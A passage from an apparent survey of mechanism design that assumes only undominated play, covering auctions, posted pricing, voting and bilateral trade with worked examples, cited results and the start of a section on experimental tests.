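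When the auctioneer knows the bundles, as in this example, doubling up to one's value is a dominant strategy. Bidders have several undominated strategies in the full auction only because their bundles are private.

### Posted prices that a buyer may refuse

The same approach can guarantee revenue. Chawla, Hartline and colleagues (2009), in *Multi-parameter Mechanism Design and Sequential Posted Pricing*, consider a seller whose buyers each want one of several services, such as any of several air journeys with at most two flights. The seller knows the distribution of each buyer's values, which are independent across services. She announces a price for every service, then offers the services one at a time while seats last.

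Suppose a traveller values a morning journey at \$200 and an evening one at \$180, and the prices are \$150 and \$100. If the seller offers the morning journey first, the traveller can accept and gain \$50, or refuse and hope to gain \$80 later. The evening journey may sell out first, so both choices are undominated. But if the evening journey is worth only \$90 to her, waiting gains her nothing, so refusing the morning journey is dominated. A buyer who values only one service above its price must therefore accept it when the seller offers it.

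This restriction on behaviour alone guarantees an eighth of the highest expected revenue of any deterministic truthful mechanism that buyers are free to decline. No general formula for this revenue exists, so Chawla and colleagues use an upper bound that they can calculate. They split each buyer into several imaginary copies, each of whom wants a single service. The copies compete with one another, so a seller can earn at least as much from them as from the original buyers. They can calculate the most a seller could expect to earn from the copies because Roger Myerson had already found the best auction for buyers who each want one thing.

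Let $x_j$ be the probability that Myerson's auction sells service $j$ to its copy. The seller sets the price $p_j$ so that the buyer's value exceeds it with probability $x_j/2$, and she makes her offers from the highest price to the lowest. Let $R$ be the average total price of the services that buyers value above their respective prices.

1. Myerson's auction sells at most one service to the copies of any buyer, so her probabilities $x_j$ add up to at most 1. The chance that she values some other service above its price is therefore at most one half. Refusals can then cost the seller at most $R/2$.
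2. Earlier sales may use up the capacity for a service before its turn comes. Because the expensive services come first, and because the seller has halved the probabilities, this costs her on average no more than she earns.
3. If she earns $S$, then $S + S + R/2 \ge R$, so $S \ge R/4$.
4. Halving the probability of a sale never lowers the price, so $R$ is at least half of the benchmark. Her revenue is therefore at least an eighth of it.

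An eighth is not much, and the seller can sometimes do better. With one hotel room and two guests whose values are spread evenly between \$100 and \$200, the best auction earns \$133 on average, while offering the room to one guest at \$150 and then to the other at \$100 earns \$125. For several kinds of room, Chawla and colleagues have a truthful mechanism that shows each guest all the available rooms at once and guarantees about 15 per cent of the benchmark. The weaker assumption is useful for problems like the two-flight journeys, where they have no comparable truthful mechanism.

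*Prior-free Dynamic Mechanism Design With Limited Liability* (Braverman, Schneider and Weinberg, 2021) studies a seller with one item to sell in each of many rounds, where bidders never pay more in a round than the value they receive in it. The benchmark is the second-highest total value for the whole series, which the seller could earn by auctioning the series at the start if bidders were willing to pay in advance. With $k$ bidders, the paper's simple truthful mechanism guarantees $1/(ke)$ of the benchmark, which is less than 4 per cent for ten bidders. A mechanism that relies on undominated play guarantees a fraction that does not depend on the number of bidders.

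That mechanism sells half of each item in a first-price auction. Each payment also buys the bidder a share of the other half in every later round. If $V$ is the seller's estimate of the benchmark, each dollar buys a fraction $5/V$ of all the remaining items. As long as those items are worth more than $V/5$ to a bidder, that fraction is worth more than a dollar. Bidding below the value of the auctioned half is then dominated. The argument requires bidders to submit all their bids at the start. If they could react to each other, they might threaten to punish anyone who bids too much, and low bids could be undominated again.

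### Welfare bounds that assume no overbidding

Much of the research on simple auctions instead limits bids by assuming that bidders reach an equilibrium and do not overbid. Its usual measure is the *price of anarchy*, the best possible total value divided by the total value in the worst equilibrium. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (Feldman, Fu and colleagues, 2012) studies separate auctions for many items held at the same time, with bidders for whom a collection is never worth more than the sum of its parts. The price of anarchy is at most 2 if the auctions are first-price and at most 4 if they are second-price. The second bound assumes that no bidder's bids on any set of items add up to more than the set is worth to her.

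Let $W$ be the total value in equilibrium and $W^*$ the highest possible. In both first-price and second-price auctions, the bidders' combined profit is at least $W^*/2$ minus the sum of the winning bids. First-price winners pay their bids, so adding the payments to the profits gives $W \ge W^*/2$. Second-price winners usually pay less than they bid, so the payments do not cancel the winning bids. But if nobody overbids, the winning bids add up to at most $W$, so $W \ge W^*/2 - W$ and therefore $W \ge W^*/4$.

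In a second-price auction for one item, a bidder who avoids dominated bids never bids more than the item is worth to her. In simultaneous auctions, however, her undominated bids can add up to more than the items are worth to her, so avoiding dominated bids doesn't justify the assumption of no overbidding. Feldman and colleagues show how much this matters.

Suppose ten bidders compete for ten items. Nine of them each want either an item of their own or the tenth item, and value either one at 0.99. The last bidder wants any one of the first nine items and values it at 1. She bids 1 on all nine, which is undominated for the same reason as bidding 0.8 on each of two flats in the earlier example. The other nine bid 0 on their own items and 0.99 on the tenth.

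The last bidder wins nine items for nothing but can use only one. One other bidder gets the tenth item, so the total value is 1.99, compared with a best possible total of 9.91. Nobody can gain by changing her bids, because any of the other nine bidders would have to pay 1 for an item worth 0.99 to her. The loss grows in proportion to the number of bidders and items, so no constant bound holds for undominated bids, even in equilibrium.

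The assumption of no overbidding is better understood as a claim that bidders are cautious. A bidder who follows it cannot lose money, whatever her rivals do. But it excludes some sensible bids. Suppose a bidder wants one of two items and values either at 1. Her rival values one item at 0.9 and the other at 1.1, and bids truthfully, but she does not know which item is which. Her best reply is to bid 0.95 on both, which wins her the cheaper item and a profit of 0.1. The assumption rules this out because her bids add up to 1.9, while the two items together are worth only 1 to her. Feldman and colleagues prove that the bound of 4 also holds under a weaker version, which only requires that, on average, the sum of a bidder's winning bids not exceed the value of what she wins. That version allows the bids of 0.95 but still rules out best replies in other examples.

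Bidding too little can also reduce welfare, as the nine bids of 0 do here. Feldman and Shabtai (2020), in *Simultaneous 2nd Price Item Auctions with No-Underbidding*, add the assumption that nobody bids less for an item than the value it would add to what she has. They cite empirical studies of second-price auctions to support this assumption. If bidders with submodular values neither overbid nor underbid, every equilibrium achieves at least two thirds of the best total value. Without the new assumption, the earlier guarantee was half.

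### What dominant strategies cost

The weaker concept makes vaguer predictions, so it is worth using only if dominant strategies are hard to provide. Computer scientists often settle for a property slightly weaker than dominance, *ex-post* truthfulness, which means that following the prescribed strategy is best as long as the others follow theirs. Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022), in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, illustrate the difference with a second-price auction in which people bid in turn and in public. Suppose the first bidder's value is 10, and her rival plans to bid 9 if she bids exactly 10 and 0 otherwise. Bidding 10 then gains her 1, while bidding 11 gains her 10, so bidding truthfully is not a dominant strategy, even though it is best against truthful rivals.

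Protecting bidders against such conditional plans limits how much a mechanism can adapt to earlier messages. Dobzinski and colleagues used this to show that when bidders may have any values for bundles, a deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism needs exponential communication to do noticeably better than a factor of $m$. In *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (October 2026), Qiu found the exact rate of growth for this case and proved the first such limits for two narrower classes of values. The table shows how the factors grow with the number of goods when communication is polynomial, ignoring constants.

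| Bidders' values for bundles | Algorithms that ignore incentives | Deterministic dominant-strategy mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Any | $\sqrt{m}$ | $m/\log m$, which a known mechanism achieves |
| XOS: the highest total from any of several lists of item values | Constant | At least $(m/\log m)^{1/5}$ |
| Gross substitutes: a higher price for one good never reduces demand for another | 1, the best allocation | At least $(m/\log m)^{1/7}$ |

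The last row is the most surprising, because the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism finds the best allocation for these bidders with little communication and is ex-post truthful. However, the limits describe very large problems, and the hard examples in Qiu's proof begin at about 400 billion goods.

These results do not show that undominated strategies would do better. The doubling auction's guarantee depends on $\log v_{\max}$, while Qiu allows values so far apart that this logarithm can be exponential in the number of goods. The auction could then take exponentially many rounds, and its guarantee would be worthless. A designer can also keep dominant strategies by randomizing over several mechanisms. Dobzinski and colleagues cite a randomized dominant-strategy mechanism that achieves a factor of about $\sqrt{m}$ for any values, and Qiu cites one that achieves $(\log\log m)^2$ for XOS values.

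The case for the weaker concept is much stronger when the obstacle is computation. For submodular bidders, a fast algorithm that ignores incentives comes within a factor of 1.58 of the best total value, but achieving even a factor of $m^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ with a truthful mechanism is NP-hard for any $\varepsilon > 0$. Cai and colleagues get around this with a mechanism that offers the remaining goods to one bidder at a time at posted prices. Finding a bidder's best purchase is NP-hard, so they advise her to go through the goods in any order and buy each one that adds at least twice its price to the value of what she has already chosen, unless she already has a better purchase in mind.

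A bidder who follows this advice provably gains at least half of what her best purchase would gain her if all prices were doubled. With suitable prices, this guarantees a quarter of the best total value. Goods that sell bring in revenue, and goods that do not sell were available to the bidders who would get them in the best allocation, so those bidders must have found something else nearly as good. The seller does not know the right prices in advance, and learning them raises the approximation factor from 4 to a constant times $(\log\log m)^3$. Ignoring constants, this is about 80 for a million goods, while $\sqrt{m}$ is 1,000.

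Babaioff and colleagues asked in 2009 whether algorithmic implementation could ever beat every dominant-strategy mechanism. It can for submodular bidders with limited computing power, unless P = NP. A bidder who can work out her best purchase has a dominant strategy in the same mechanism, and the guarantee covers her too, because the advice would never be to change that strategy.

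## What a designer can achieve by assuming only undominated play

The previous section gave guarantees for particular mechanisms. A more basic question is which goals any mechanism could reach if we assume only that agents avoid dominated strategies. A goal specifies which outcomes the designer would accept for each combination of the agents' preferences. As before, a mechanism implements the goal if undominated play always leads to an acceptable outcome.

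Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, proved that a designer can achieve almost any goal if she may use any mechanism. His proof relies on infinite chains of strategies in which each strategy dominates the one before it, so none of them is undominated. These chains make the result hard to believe as a prediction, and most later work excludes them.

### Giving an agent what she does not want

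*Implementation in Undominated Strategies via Bounded Mechanisms* (Sen, 2021) describes an example of Jackson's with two agents and two alternatives, say a library and a pool. Agent 2 prefers the library. Agent 1 may prefer either, and only she knows which. The designer wants to build whichever one agent 1 likes *less*, but asking her would fail because she would lie.

Jackson's mechanism gives both agents infinitely many messages. Agent 1 can send $P$, $Q$, or any of $U_1, U_2, \ldots$ or $D_1, D_2, \ldots$. Agent 2 can send $M$, or any of $L_1, L_2, \ldots$ or $R_1, R_2, \ldots$. The table shows what the designer builds for each pair of messages.

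| Agent 1's message | Against $M$ | Against $L_j$ | Against $R_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | Pool | Library | Library |
| $U_k$ | Pool | Pool if $j < k$, otherwise library | Pool |
| $Q$ | Library | Pool | Pool |
| $D_k$ | Library | Library | Library if $j \le k$, otherwise pool |

Suppose agent 1 prefers the library.

- $P$ dominates every $U$ message. Both give the pool against $M$, but $P$ gives the library against everything else.
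- $D_1$ dominates $Q$, because it gives the library in every case where $Q$ does and in many others.
- $D_2$ dominates $D_1$, because it also gives the library against $R_2$. In the same way $D_3$ dominates $D_2$, and so on without end.
- Nothing dominates $P$. Every $D$ message gives the pool against some $R$ message, where $P$ gives the library.

Her only undominated message is therefore $P$. If she prefers the pool, the same reasoning with the $U$ messages leaves only $Q$. Agent 2's only undominated message is $M$, since each $L$ message is dominated by the next one, $L_1$ dominates every $R$ message, and only $M$ gives the library against $Q$. So the agents send $P$ and $M$ and get the pool when agent 1 wants the library, and they send $Q$ and $M$ and get the library when she wants the pool.

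It is hard to see why agent 1 would behave like this. If she wants the library, any $D$ message gets it for her against $M$, agent 2's only undominated message. The elimination rule discards $D_1$ because $D_2$ is better, $D_2$ because $D_3$ is better, and so on. This leaves $P$, which does worse against $M$ than every message in the chain. Jackson's general construction similarly includes a part that rewards the agent who announces the highest integer. He calls such devices "tail-chasing".

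### Bounded mechanisms

Jackson's remedy was to consider only *bounded* mechanisms, in which every dominated strategy is dominated by an undominated strategy. The library mechanism is not bounded, because only other $D$ messages dominate $D_1$, and all of them are dominated too. Every finite mechanism is bounded, and so are some infinite ones, such as the first-price and second-price auctions.

Boundedness greatly reduces what a designer can achieve when she insists on a single outcome in each case. Suppose a bounded mechanism implements such a rule, and an agent considers acting as if she had different preferences. She would then send a message that is undominated under the false preferences. There are two possibilities:

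1. The message is also undominated under her true preferences. It then leads to the outcome that the rule requires for those.
2. Some message that is undominated under her true preferences dominates it, and so gives her an outcome she likes at least as much.

In both cases she likes the outcome required for her true preferences at least as much as the one required for the false ones. A mechanism in which people report their preferences and the designer applies the rule would therefore be truthful. When a rule requires exactly one outcome in each case, a designer who assumes only undominated play can achieve nothing that a truthful mechanism could not.

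A designer has more freedom when the goal allows several acceptable outcomes. The same argument then shows only that, for each outcome acceptable under the false preferences, the agent likes *some* outcome acceptable under the true ones at least as much. Jackson calls this condition *strategy-resistance*. Suppose a seller would accept selling to a buyer with value 0.8 at a price of either 0.5 or 0.8. The buyer must like the sale at 0.5, her better acceptable outcome, at least as much as any outcome that would be acceptable if she had a different value. The condition doesn't limit how bad the sale at 0.8 can be for her.

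Strategy-resistance is necessary but not sufficient for a bounded mechanism to implement a goal. Sen cites Ohseto's proof that in certain cases no bounded mechanism implements the plurality goal, even though that goal is strategy-resistant. Jackson also required that undominated play be able to reach every acceptable outcome. Carroll drops this requirement because a designer who cannot predict which undominated strategies agents will choose could not count on reaching any particular outcome anyway.

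A designer can achieve much more, even with bounded mechanisms, by also assuming that agents play an equilibrium. *Undominated Nash Implementation in Bounded Mechanisms* (1994) considers Nash equilibria in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy, and finds conditions for implementation that hold in virtually all economic environments. The drawback is that agents have to anticipate each other's strategies correctly.

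### Voting without a dictator

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns voting rules that pick one winner when voters may rank the alternatives in any order. If at least three alternatives can win, the only truthful rule is dictatorship, where one fixed voter always gets her favourite. By Jackson's argument, assuming only undominated play lets the designer avoid this result only if she accepts several possible outcomes instead of requiring a single winner.

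In 1991, Börgers found that a designer who accepts any *Pareto-efficient* alternative, meaning that switching to any other would make some voter worse off, can use a non-dictatorial procedure. The simplest asks each of $n$ voters for a ranking and a whole number from 1 to $n$. The designer adds up the numbers, divides by $n$ and uses the remainder to pick one voter, whose top-ranked alternative wins. If three voters name 2, 3 and 3, for example, the total is 8, the remainder is 2, and the third voter decides.

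A voter should always report her true favourite, because her ranking matters only when she is the one who decides. Any number she reports is undominated, since no number makes her the decider in every case. The winner is therefore always the decider's favourite, so the outcome is efficient.

This procedure never picks a compromise. Suppose two friends are choosing a holiday, and one ranks the beach first, the lake second and the mountains last, while the other has the opposite ranking. The lake is the compromise. It is efficient and may be the best choice, but it is nobody's favourite. According to Mukherjee, Muto and Ramaekers (2017), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies with Partially Honest Agents*, Börgers proved that with two agents or with three alternatives, no bounded mechanism that always chooses efficiently can *require* a compromise for any combination of rankings.

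The holiday example shows why. Suppose a bounded mechanism always picks the lake for the two rankings above. The table adds one ranking for each friend, with her second and third choices swapped.

| | Friend 2: mountains, lake, beach | Friend 2: mountains, beach, lake |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend 1: beach, lake, mountains** | Lake, as required | Beach |
| **Friend 1: beach, mountains, lake** | Mountains | Contradiction |

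1. In the bottom-left case, both friends prefer the mountains to the lake, so efficiency excludes the lake. The beach is impossible too. If friend 1 could get the beach here, boundedness would give her an undominated message that also gets it in the top-left case, where the outcome is always the lake. That leaves the mountains.
2. In the top-right case, both prefer the beach to the lake. The same argument with the friends exchanged excludes the mountains and leaves the beach.
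3. In the bottom-right case, friend 1 has an undominated message that does at least as well for her as one she might send in the top row. In the top-right case that one always gets her the beach, so here she can make sure of the beach. By the same reasoning, friend 2 has an undominated message that makes sure of the mountains. If both send these messages, the mechanism would have to pick both places.

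The designer can still *allow* compromises. Sen reports that Börgers used a variant of approval voting, in which voters name all the alternatives they approve of, to implement the goal of accepting every efficient outcome when there are three alternatives. The variant fails for four or more. Allowing compromises is difficult because a message that secures a voter's favourite tends to dominate every message that could lead to a compromise. Without such a message, though, lying about her ranking may survive elimination.

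Mukherjee, Muto and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation in undominated strategies by bounded mechanisms*, solved this problem for any number of alternatives. Their mechanism extends the procedure with numbers and remainders. Sen describes each voter as choosing between "blue", which can give her favourite, and "green", which can lead to a compromise. The mechanism makes green strictly better than blue in some situations, so that blue does not dominate green, without ever choosing an inefficient alternative.

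The friends may therefore end up at the lake, but nothing guarantees it. *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?* (Li and Dworczak, 2020) points out that the mechanism also needs infinitely many messages for each voter. Mukherjee, Muto and Ramaekers obtained a finite mechanism by assuming that voters are "partially honest", meaning that they prefer to report truthfully whenever lying would not improve the outcome.

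### Why unused strategies matter

In the revelation principle for dominant strategies, the designer keeps one optimal strategy for each possible set of preferences and deletes the rest. The remaining strategies are still optimal because they were best against everything the other players could do, and the deletion only removes some of those players' options.

Undominated strategies lack this stability. In the market-stall example, stalls A and B earn the same if the rival opens to the north, and A earns more if the rival opens to the south. Suppose opening to the south is dominated for the rival, and the designer deletes that option because the rival will never use it. A and B now always earn the same, so B, which A used to dominate, becomes undominated. D becomes dominated, because it was only good against a rival in the south. The trader's undominated choices therefore change from A and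 D to A and B.

A designer can exploit this by adding options that no one will use. Suppose she adds a box and a button to a second-price auction with two bidders. A bidder who ticks the box pays the seller an extra 0.01, whether she wins or loses. A bidder who presses the button gives up the good, and must pay her rival 1 if the rival has ticked the box. Pressing the button is dominated by bidding truthfully. Ticking the box is undominated, because a bidder who ticks it gains 0.99 if her rival presses the button. Both bidders therefore bid their true values, and each may tick the box. The seller never earns less than in the ordinary auction and may earn up to 0.02 more. If the designer removes the button, ticking the box becomes dominated and the seller can no longer earn the extra revenue.

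In *Implementation in undominated strategies with applications to auction design, public good provision*, Mukherjee, Muto and Sen (2024) develop a much more general version of this idea using finite mechanisms. In their auction, the highest bidder pays either what she would pay in a second-price auction with a reserve price or her full value. For public goods, they find a mechanism that always makes the efficient decision and whose deficit is never larger, and sometimes smaller, than that of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism.

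These improvements depend on agents making choices that benefit the designer but leave themselves worse off. In the auction with the box, a bidder would have to think there was more than a 1 per cent chance that her rival would press the button. Li and Dworczak acknowledge that a sufficiently pessimistic designer may be indifferent between such a mechanism and the truthful one it improves on.

### Two agents, two types and any number of strategies

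If unused strategies matter, a designer may need many of them. Carroll proves that there is no general limit, even for two agents who each have two possible types, or sets of preferences. With dominant strategies, two strategies per agent are enough, by the revelation principle. With undominated strategies, for any number $N$, there is a goal for such agents that a finite mechanism can implement, but only if it gives each agent at least $N$ strategies.

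In Carroll's goals, no outcome is acceptable for more than one combination of types. Let agent 1's types be E and O.

1. No strategy is undominated for both types, because its outcomes would then have to be acceptable for both.
2. Take a strategy that is undominated for E. It is dominated for O, and since the mechanism is finite, some strategy that is undominated for O dominates it. For E, that strategy is in turn dominated by one that is undominated for E.
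3. Continuing in this way, the sequence must eventually return to an earlier strategy. It forms a cycle in which the steps are improvements for O and for E in turn.
4. Agent 2 has such a cycle too. Combining the two cycles gives a rectangular table of outcomes, with a row for each strategy in agent 1's cycle and a column for each in agent 2's.

Carroll then chooses preferences that no small table can satisfy. The outcomes are the squares of a large board. Both of agent 1's types care first about which column a square is in. Within a column they rank the squares identically, except for one special square that O ranks lower than E does. If the two types agreed about every square in a cycle, each step would improve the outcome for both, and the cycle could not return to its start, so agent 1's cycle must include the special square. The same holds for agent 2 with rows and columns exchanged.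 Carroll positions the special squares so that including one brings in a new row or column with its own special square, and this continues until the table has at least $N$ rows and $N$ columns.

The construction requires both agents to have more than one possible type and the number of outcomes to grow without limit. If only one agent has more than one type, one strategy per type is enough. For any fixed number of agents and outcomes, some fixed number of strategies is enough for every implementable goal. Carroll concludes that no general simplifying principle exists, but that settings with more structure, such as auctions, may have simple answers.

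### The best guarantee in auctions

Yamashita (2014), in *Implementation in Weakly Undominated Strategies, with Applications to Auctions and Bilateral Trade*, found such answers by looking for an upper bound instead of searching through all mechanisms. His designer has a probability distribution over the agents' values. For each combination of values, she assumes the worst outcome that undominated strategies could produce. The average of these worst outcomes over the distribution is the mechanism's *performance guarantee*.

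Consider any finite auction that bidders can opt out of, and suppose for simplicity that values rise in steps of 0.1.

1. A bidder with value 0 has an undominated message that never does worse for her than opting out.
2. A bidder with value 0.1 has an undominated message that never does worse for her than that one. A bidder with value 0.2 has one that never does worse than the message of the bidder with value 0.1, and so on.
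3. Suppose the message for value 0.1 wins with probability $q$ against certain rival messages. A bidder with value 0.2 who sent it would earn $0.1q$ more than a bidder with value 0.1. Her own message must earn her at least as much.

Adding up these gains and making the steps very small gives a minimum profit for every bidder. If $q(v, r)$ is the probability that a bidder with value $v$ wins against rivals with values $r$, and $p(v, r)$ is her average payment, then

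$$v\,q(v, r) - p(v, r) \ge \int_0^v q(z, r)\,dz.$$

Bidders might send these messages, since all of them are undominated, so the auction cannot guarantee more than the designer would get from them. No auction's guarantee can therefore exceed the best average result among all rules $q$ and $p$ that satisfy the inequality. Finding that best result is a standard problem, even though the set of possible mechanisms is unmanageable.

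Suppose a seller wants to maximize revenue from two bidders whose values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Selling to a bidder with value $v$ contributes $2v - 1$ to the upper bound on revenue. The seller should therefore sell to the bidder with the higher value if that value is above 0.5, and otherwise keep the good. The bound is then $5/12$, or about 0.417.

A second-price auction with a reserve price of 0.5 reaches the bound, because bidders with values above the reserve have only one undominated bid, which is their true value. A first-price auction with the same reserve guarantees expected revenue of only 0.375, because at least one bidder has a value above 0.5 with probability 0.75, but the highest bid may be barely more than 0.5.

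Yamashita proves that, under three conditions, a second-price auction with a suitable reserve price has the best guarantee for revenue, welfare or any weighted average of the two. Every combination of values must be possible, the distribution must treat the bidders alike, and a bidder's contribution to the upper bound, like $2v - 1$ above, must rise with her own value and never rise with her rivals' values. The reserve price may depend on the rivals' bids. His mechanisms are finite, so strictly the auction needs small bid steps and comes arbitrarily close to the bound.

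This is consistent with the finding that a designer can improve on the second-price auction. The auction with the box and the button sometimes earns more than the second-price auction, and in the worst case, when nobody ticks the box, it earns the same.

### An optimal auction that is not truthful

Yamashita's method also covers auctions where a bidder's value depends on what her rivals know. Suppose companies bidding for an oil field each have their own estimate of the amount of oil and know their own drilling costs. From its own estimate, a company might know only that the field is worth between 1 and 2, depending on the other companies' estimates. In a second-price auction, bids below 1 and above 2 are dominated, but any bid in between may be undominated, as it was for bidders who were unsure of their own values.

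The second-price auction is not truthful here, because a company does not know the value it would have to report. A fixed bidding rule is also not generally best once the company learns the others' information. In the worst case, though, every company bids its lowest possible value, so the designer can set the reserve price as if those lowest values were the true ones. If the lowest values satisfy the same three conditions as before, still no other mechanism guarantees more revenue. With two companies whose lowest values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best guarantee is again $5/12$.

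This is an advantage over requiring truthfulness. Yamashita cites a theorem of Jehiel and colleagues for settings where values depend on others' information. It shows that, apart from some special but important cases, honesty is always best against honest rivals only if the rule chooses the same outcome whatever anyone reports.

### Trade between a buyer and a seller

When one seller meets one buyer, the simplest truthful mechanism is a posted price at which they trade if both agree. If the seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the best price is 0.5, and the average gain from trade is $1/8$. Trading whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost would gain $1/6$ on average. Yamashita proves that no mechanism can guarantee an average gain above $1/8$ if the designer assumes only that traders play undominated strategies.

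His theorem applies whenever the gain from trade, multiplied by the likelihood of that cost and value occurring together, rises with the buyer's value and falls with the seller's cost. If a designer arranged extra trades at a low price for buyers with values below 0.5, buyers with values just above 0.5 might hold out for that price too, and the trades lost as a result would be worth more than the extra ones.

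Without this condition, the upper bound may be unattainable. Suppose the cost and value are either 0 and 1/3, or 2/3 and 1, with equal probability. Trade always yields a gain of 1/3, and Yamashita's bound is also 1/3. But if a seller with cost 0 met a buyer with value 1, the seller would insist on at least 2/3, because this buyer would have to pay that much if the seller acted as if the cost were 2/3. The buyer would insist on paying at most 1/3, because this seller would charge no more than that if the buyer acted as if the value were 1/3. No price satisfies both. The designer never expects these two to meet, but whether a message is undominated depends on how it does against every message the other side might send, so the conflict still prevents her from guaranteeing 1/3.

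Li and Dworczak give an example in which undominated strategies do guarantee more than any truthful mechanism. A platform arranges trades between two dealers, either of whom may buy or sell one unit. Dealer A values the unit at 0 or 2/3, and dealer B values it at 1/3 or 1. Both values are low with probability 2/5 and both are high with probability 2/5. The two mixed cases have probability 1/10 each. The best truthful mechanism earns the platform 4/15 on average, or about 0.267. The alternative has three steps:

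1. The platform offers B the chance to buy from A at a price of 1.
2. If B refuses, it offers A the chance to buy from B at 2/3.
3. If A also refuses, it offers B the chance to buy from A at 1/3.

The seller in any trade pays the platform a fee of 1/3. If B's value is 1, neither accepting nor refusing at the first step dominates the other. Accepting earns B 0. Refusing earns B 2/3 if A also refuses, because B can then buy at 1/3. But if A accepts, B has to sell a unit worth 1 for 2/3 minus the fee, and loses 2/3. A accepts the second offer if A's value is 2/3 and refuses if it is 0. Once the platform adjusts its prices and fee slightly to break ties, the dealers always trade at one of the three steps, and the platform earns almost exactly 1/3 whatever B decides.

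The dealers' confusion affects who buys and at what price, but the platform cares only about its fee. Li and Dworczak show that in single-item auctions with private values, no mechanism can beat the best truthful one in every case like this.

### Using what bidders believe about each other

When each agent knows her own preferences, a designer can guarantee no more by eliminating strictly dominated strategies repeatedly than by eliminating them once. Yamashita (2014), in *Strategic and structural uncertainties in robust implementation*, shows that if a finite mechanism implements a goal after many rounds of elimination, the designer can delete in advance every strategy that no type would keep. The smaller mechanism then implements the same goal after a single round, because deleting strategies never undoes strict dominance. He also proves that the goals implementable this way are exactly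 those that some mechanism achieves in every equilibrium, whatever the agents believe about each other.

The equivalence covers goals that depend only on the agents' preferences. Chen and Micali (2015), in *Mechanism design with possibilistic beliefs*, study a goal that also depends on what bidders believe. For each bidder, they take the highest amount she is sure somebody, possibly herself, would pay for the good. Their revenue benchmark is the second-highest of these amounts.

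Suppose bidders 1, 2 and 3 value a good at 100, 80 and 60. Bidder 1 knows nothing about the others, so her amount is 100. Bidder 2 is sure that one of the other two values the good at 100, but does not know which, so her amount is also 100. Bidder 3 wrongly believes that bidder 1 values the good at 150. The benchmark is 100, while a second-price auction with truthful bids earns 80.

Chen and Micali prove that undominated strategies cannot reach this benchmark even approximately, if bidders may opt out. No deterministic mechanism guarantees any fixed positive share of it, and no randomized mechanism guarantees more than half. Their proof compares two situations with two bidders who know each other's values:

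| | Bidder 1's value | Bidder 2's value | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low case | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| High case | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Suppose a deterministic mechanism guarantees a positive share of the benchmark. In the low case it must earn something, and only bidder 1 would pay, so she must be able to win at a price of at most 1. Bidder 2's value is 0 in both cases, so she has the same undominated strategies in both. If bidder 2 behaves in the high case as she might in the low case, bidder 1 can still win for at most 1, and the seller gets at most 1 per cent of the benchmark. Bidder 2 knows that bidder 1's value is 100, but she doesn't need to use this knowledge to avoid dominated strategies.

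A randomized mechanism can do a little better because it can let bidder 1 win only some of the time in the low case. To guarantee 60 per cent of the benchmark, it must let her win in that case with probability at least 0.6 for a payment of at most 1. In the high case she can then earn at least $0.6 \times 99 = 59.4$, which leaves the seller at most 40.6, less than the 60 needed for the guarantee.

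Assuming equilibrium play does not solve the problem either. Suppose the winner pays the highest amount that her rival is sure somebody would pay. Bidder 1 values the good at 70 and knows that bidder 2 values it at 90 or more, while bidder 2 values it at 100. Bidder 2 pays 90 if bidder 1 reveals what she knows and 70 if she keeps quiet. Bidder 1 loses either way, so she has no reason to prefer one over the other. Chen and Micali prove that every mechanism that guarantees more than half of the benchmark in such an equilibrium has a similar weakness.

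Their solution is to pay bidders a little for revealing what they know. Each bidder announces a whole number and states whether it is her own value or a belief about someone else's. The highest number wins and pays the second-highest, and ties go to bidders who announce their own value. Unless everyone announces 0, each of the $n$ bidders also receives a small reward of

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{4n}\left[\frac{x}{1+x} + \frac{s}{(1+V)^2}\right],$$

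where $x$ is her number, $V$ is the highest possible value, and $s$ is 1 if she says the number is her own value and 0 otherwise.

Because the reward rises with the number announced, announcing less than one's own value is strictly dominated. Suppose bidder 2 is sure that someone else values the good at 100 and that this person avoids strictly dominated strategies. She can then announce 100 as her belief, confident that she will not win, and collect a larger reward than for announcing 80. By this reasoning, every bidder announces at least the amount she is sure somebody would pay, so the seller earns at least the benchmark minus $\varepsilon$.

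The argument needs only two rounds of strict elimination, but in the second round each bidder uses her own beliefs about her rivals' values. If those beliefs are wrong, she may regret her choice. If the three bidders in the example announce 100, 100 and 150, bidder 3 wins and pays about 100 for a good worth 60 to her. The seller reaches the benchmark, but the good goes to the bidder who values it least.

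Even bidders with correct beliefs have to be extremely confident in each other. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and values up to 1,000, bidder 2 gains about 0.0002 by announcing 100 instead of 80. If the highest rival number were 99, she would win the auction but lose 19, so a chance of about one in 93,000 of that outcome is enough to make the higher announcement not worth making. Chen and Micali reply that a bidder who expects to lose a second-price auction gains nothing from taking part, so even a tiny reward gives her a better reason to do so. They add that a mechanism that earns close to the highest value can leave bidders only tiny profits, so it has to rely on people who respond to very small gains.

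## Testing the prediction on people and bidding algorithms

Every guarantee so far assumes that bidders avoid dominated bids, in some mechanisms even when a dominated bid costs them only a fraction of a cent. This is hard to check outside the laboratory, because only the bidder knows what the good is worth to her. In experiments, researchers assign the values themselves. For example, they tell a participant that a prize is worth \$34 to her, and pay her \$34 minus the price if she wins. The rules then determine which bids are undominated, and every other bid counts against the prediction.

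The prediction is much stricter in some auctions than in others. If a bidder values the item at \$34, the only undominated bid in a second-price auction is \$34, so bids of \$33 and \$35 both violate the prediction. In a first-price auction, every positive bid below \$34 is consistent with it. With three bidders and evenly spread values, the equilibrium bid would be about \$22.67, so a bid of \$30 is far from equilibrium but still consistent with the prediction. Most tests of dominance therefore use the second-price auction.

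### Dominated bids that cost nothing

Suppose the participant bids \$37 in a second-price auction. Like any overbid in this format, it hurts her only if the highest rival bid falls between her value and her bid. If she faces two rivals who bid their values, and those values are spread evenly between \$0 and \$49, this happens about 9 per cent of the time. The overbid reduces her expected profit by 13 cents from the \$5.46 she could expect from bidding truthfully.

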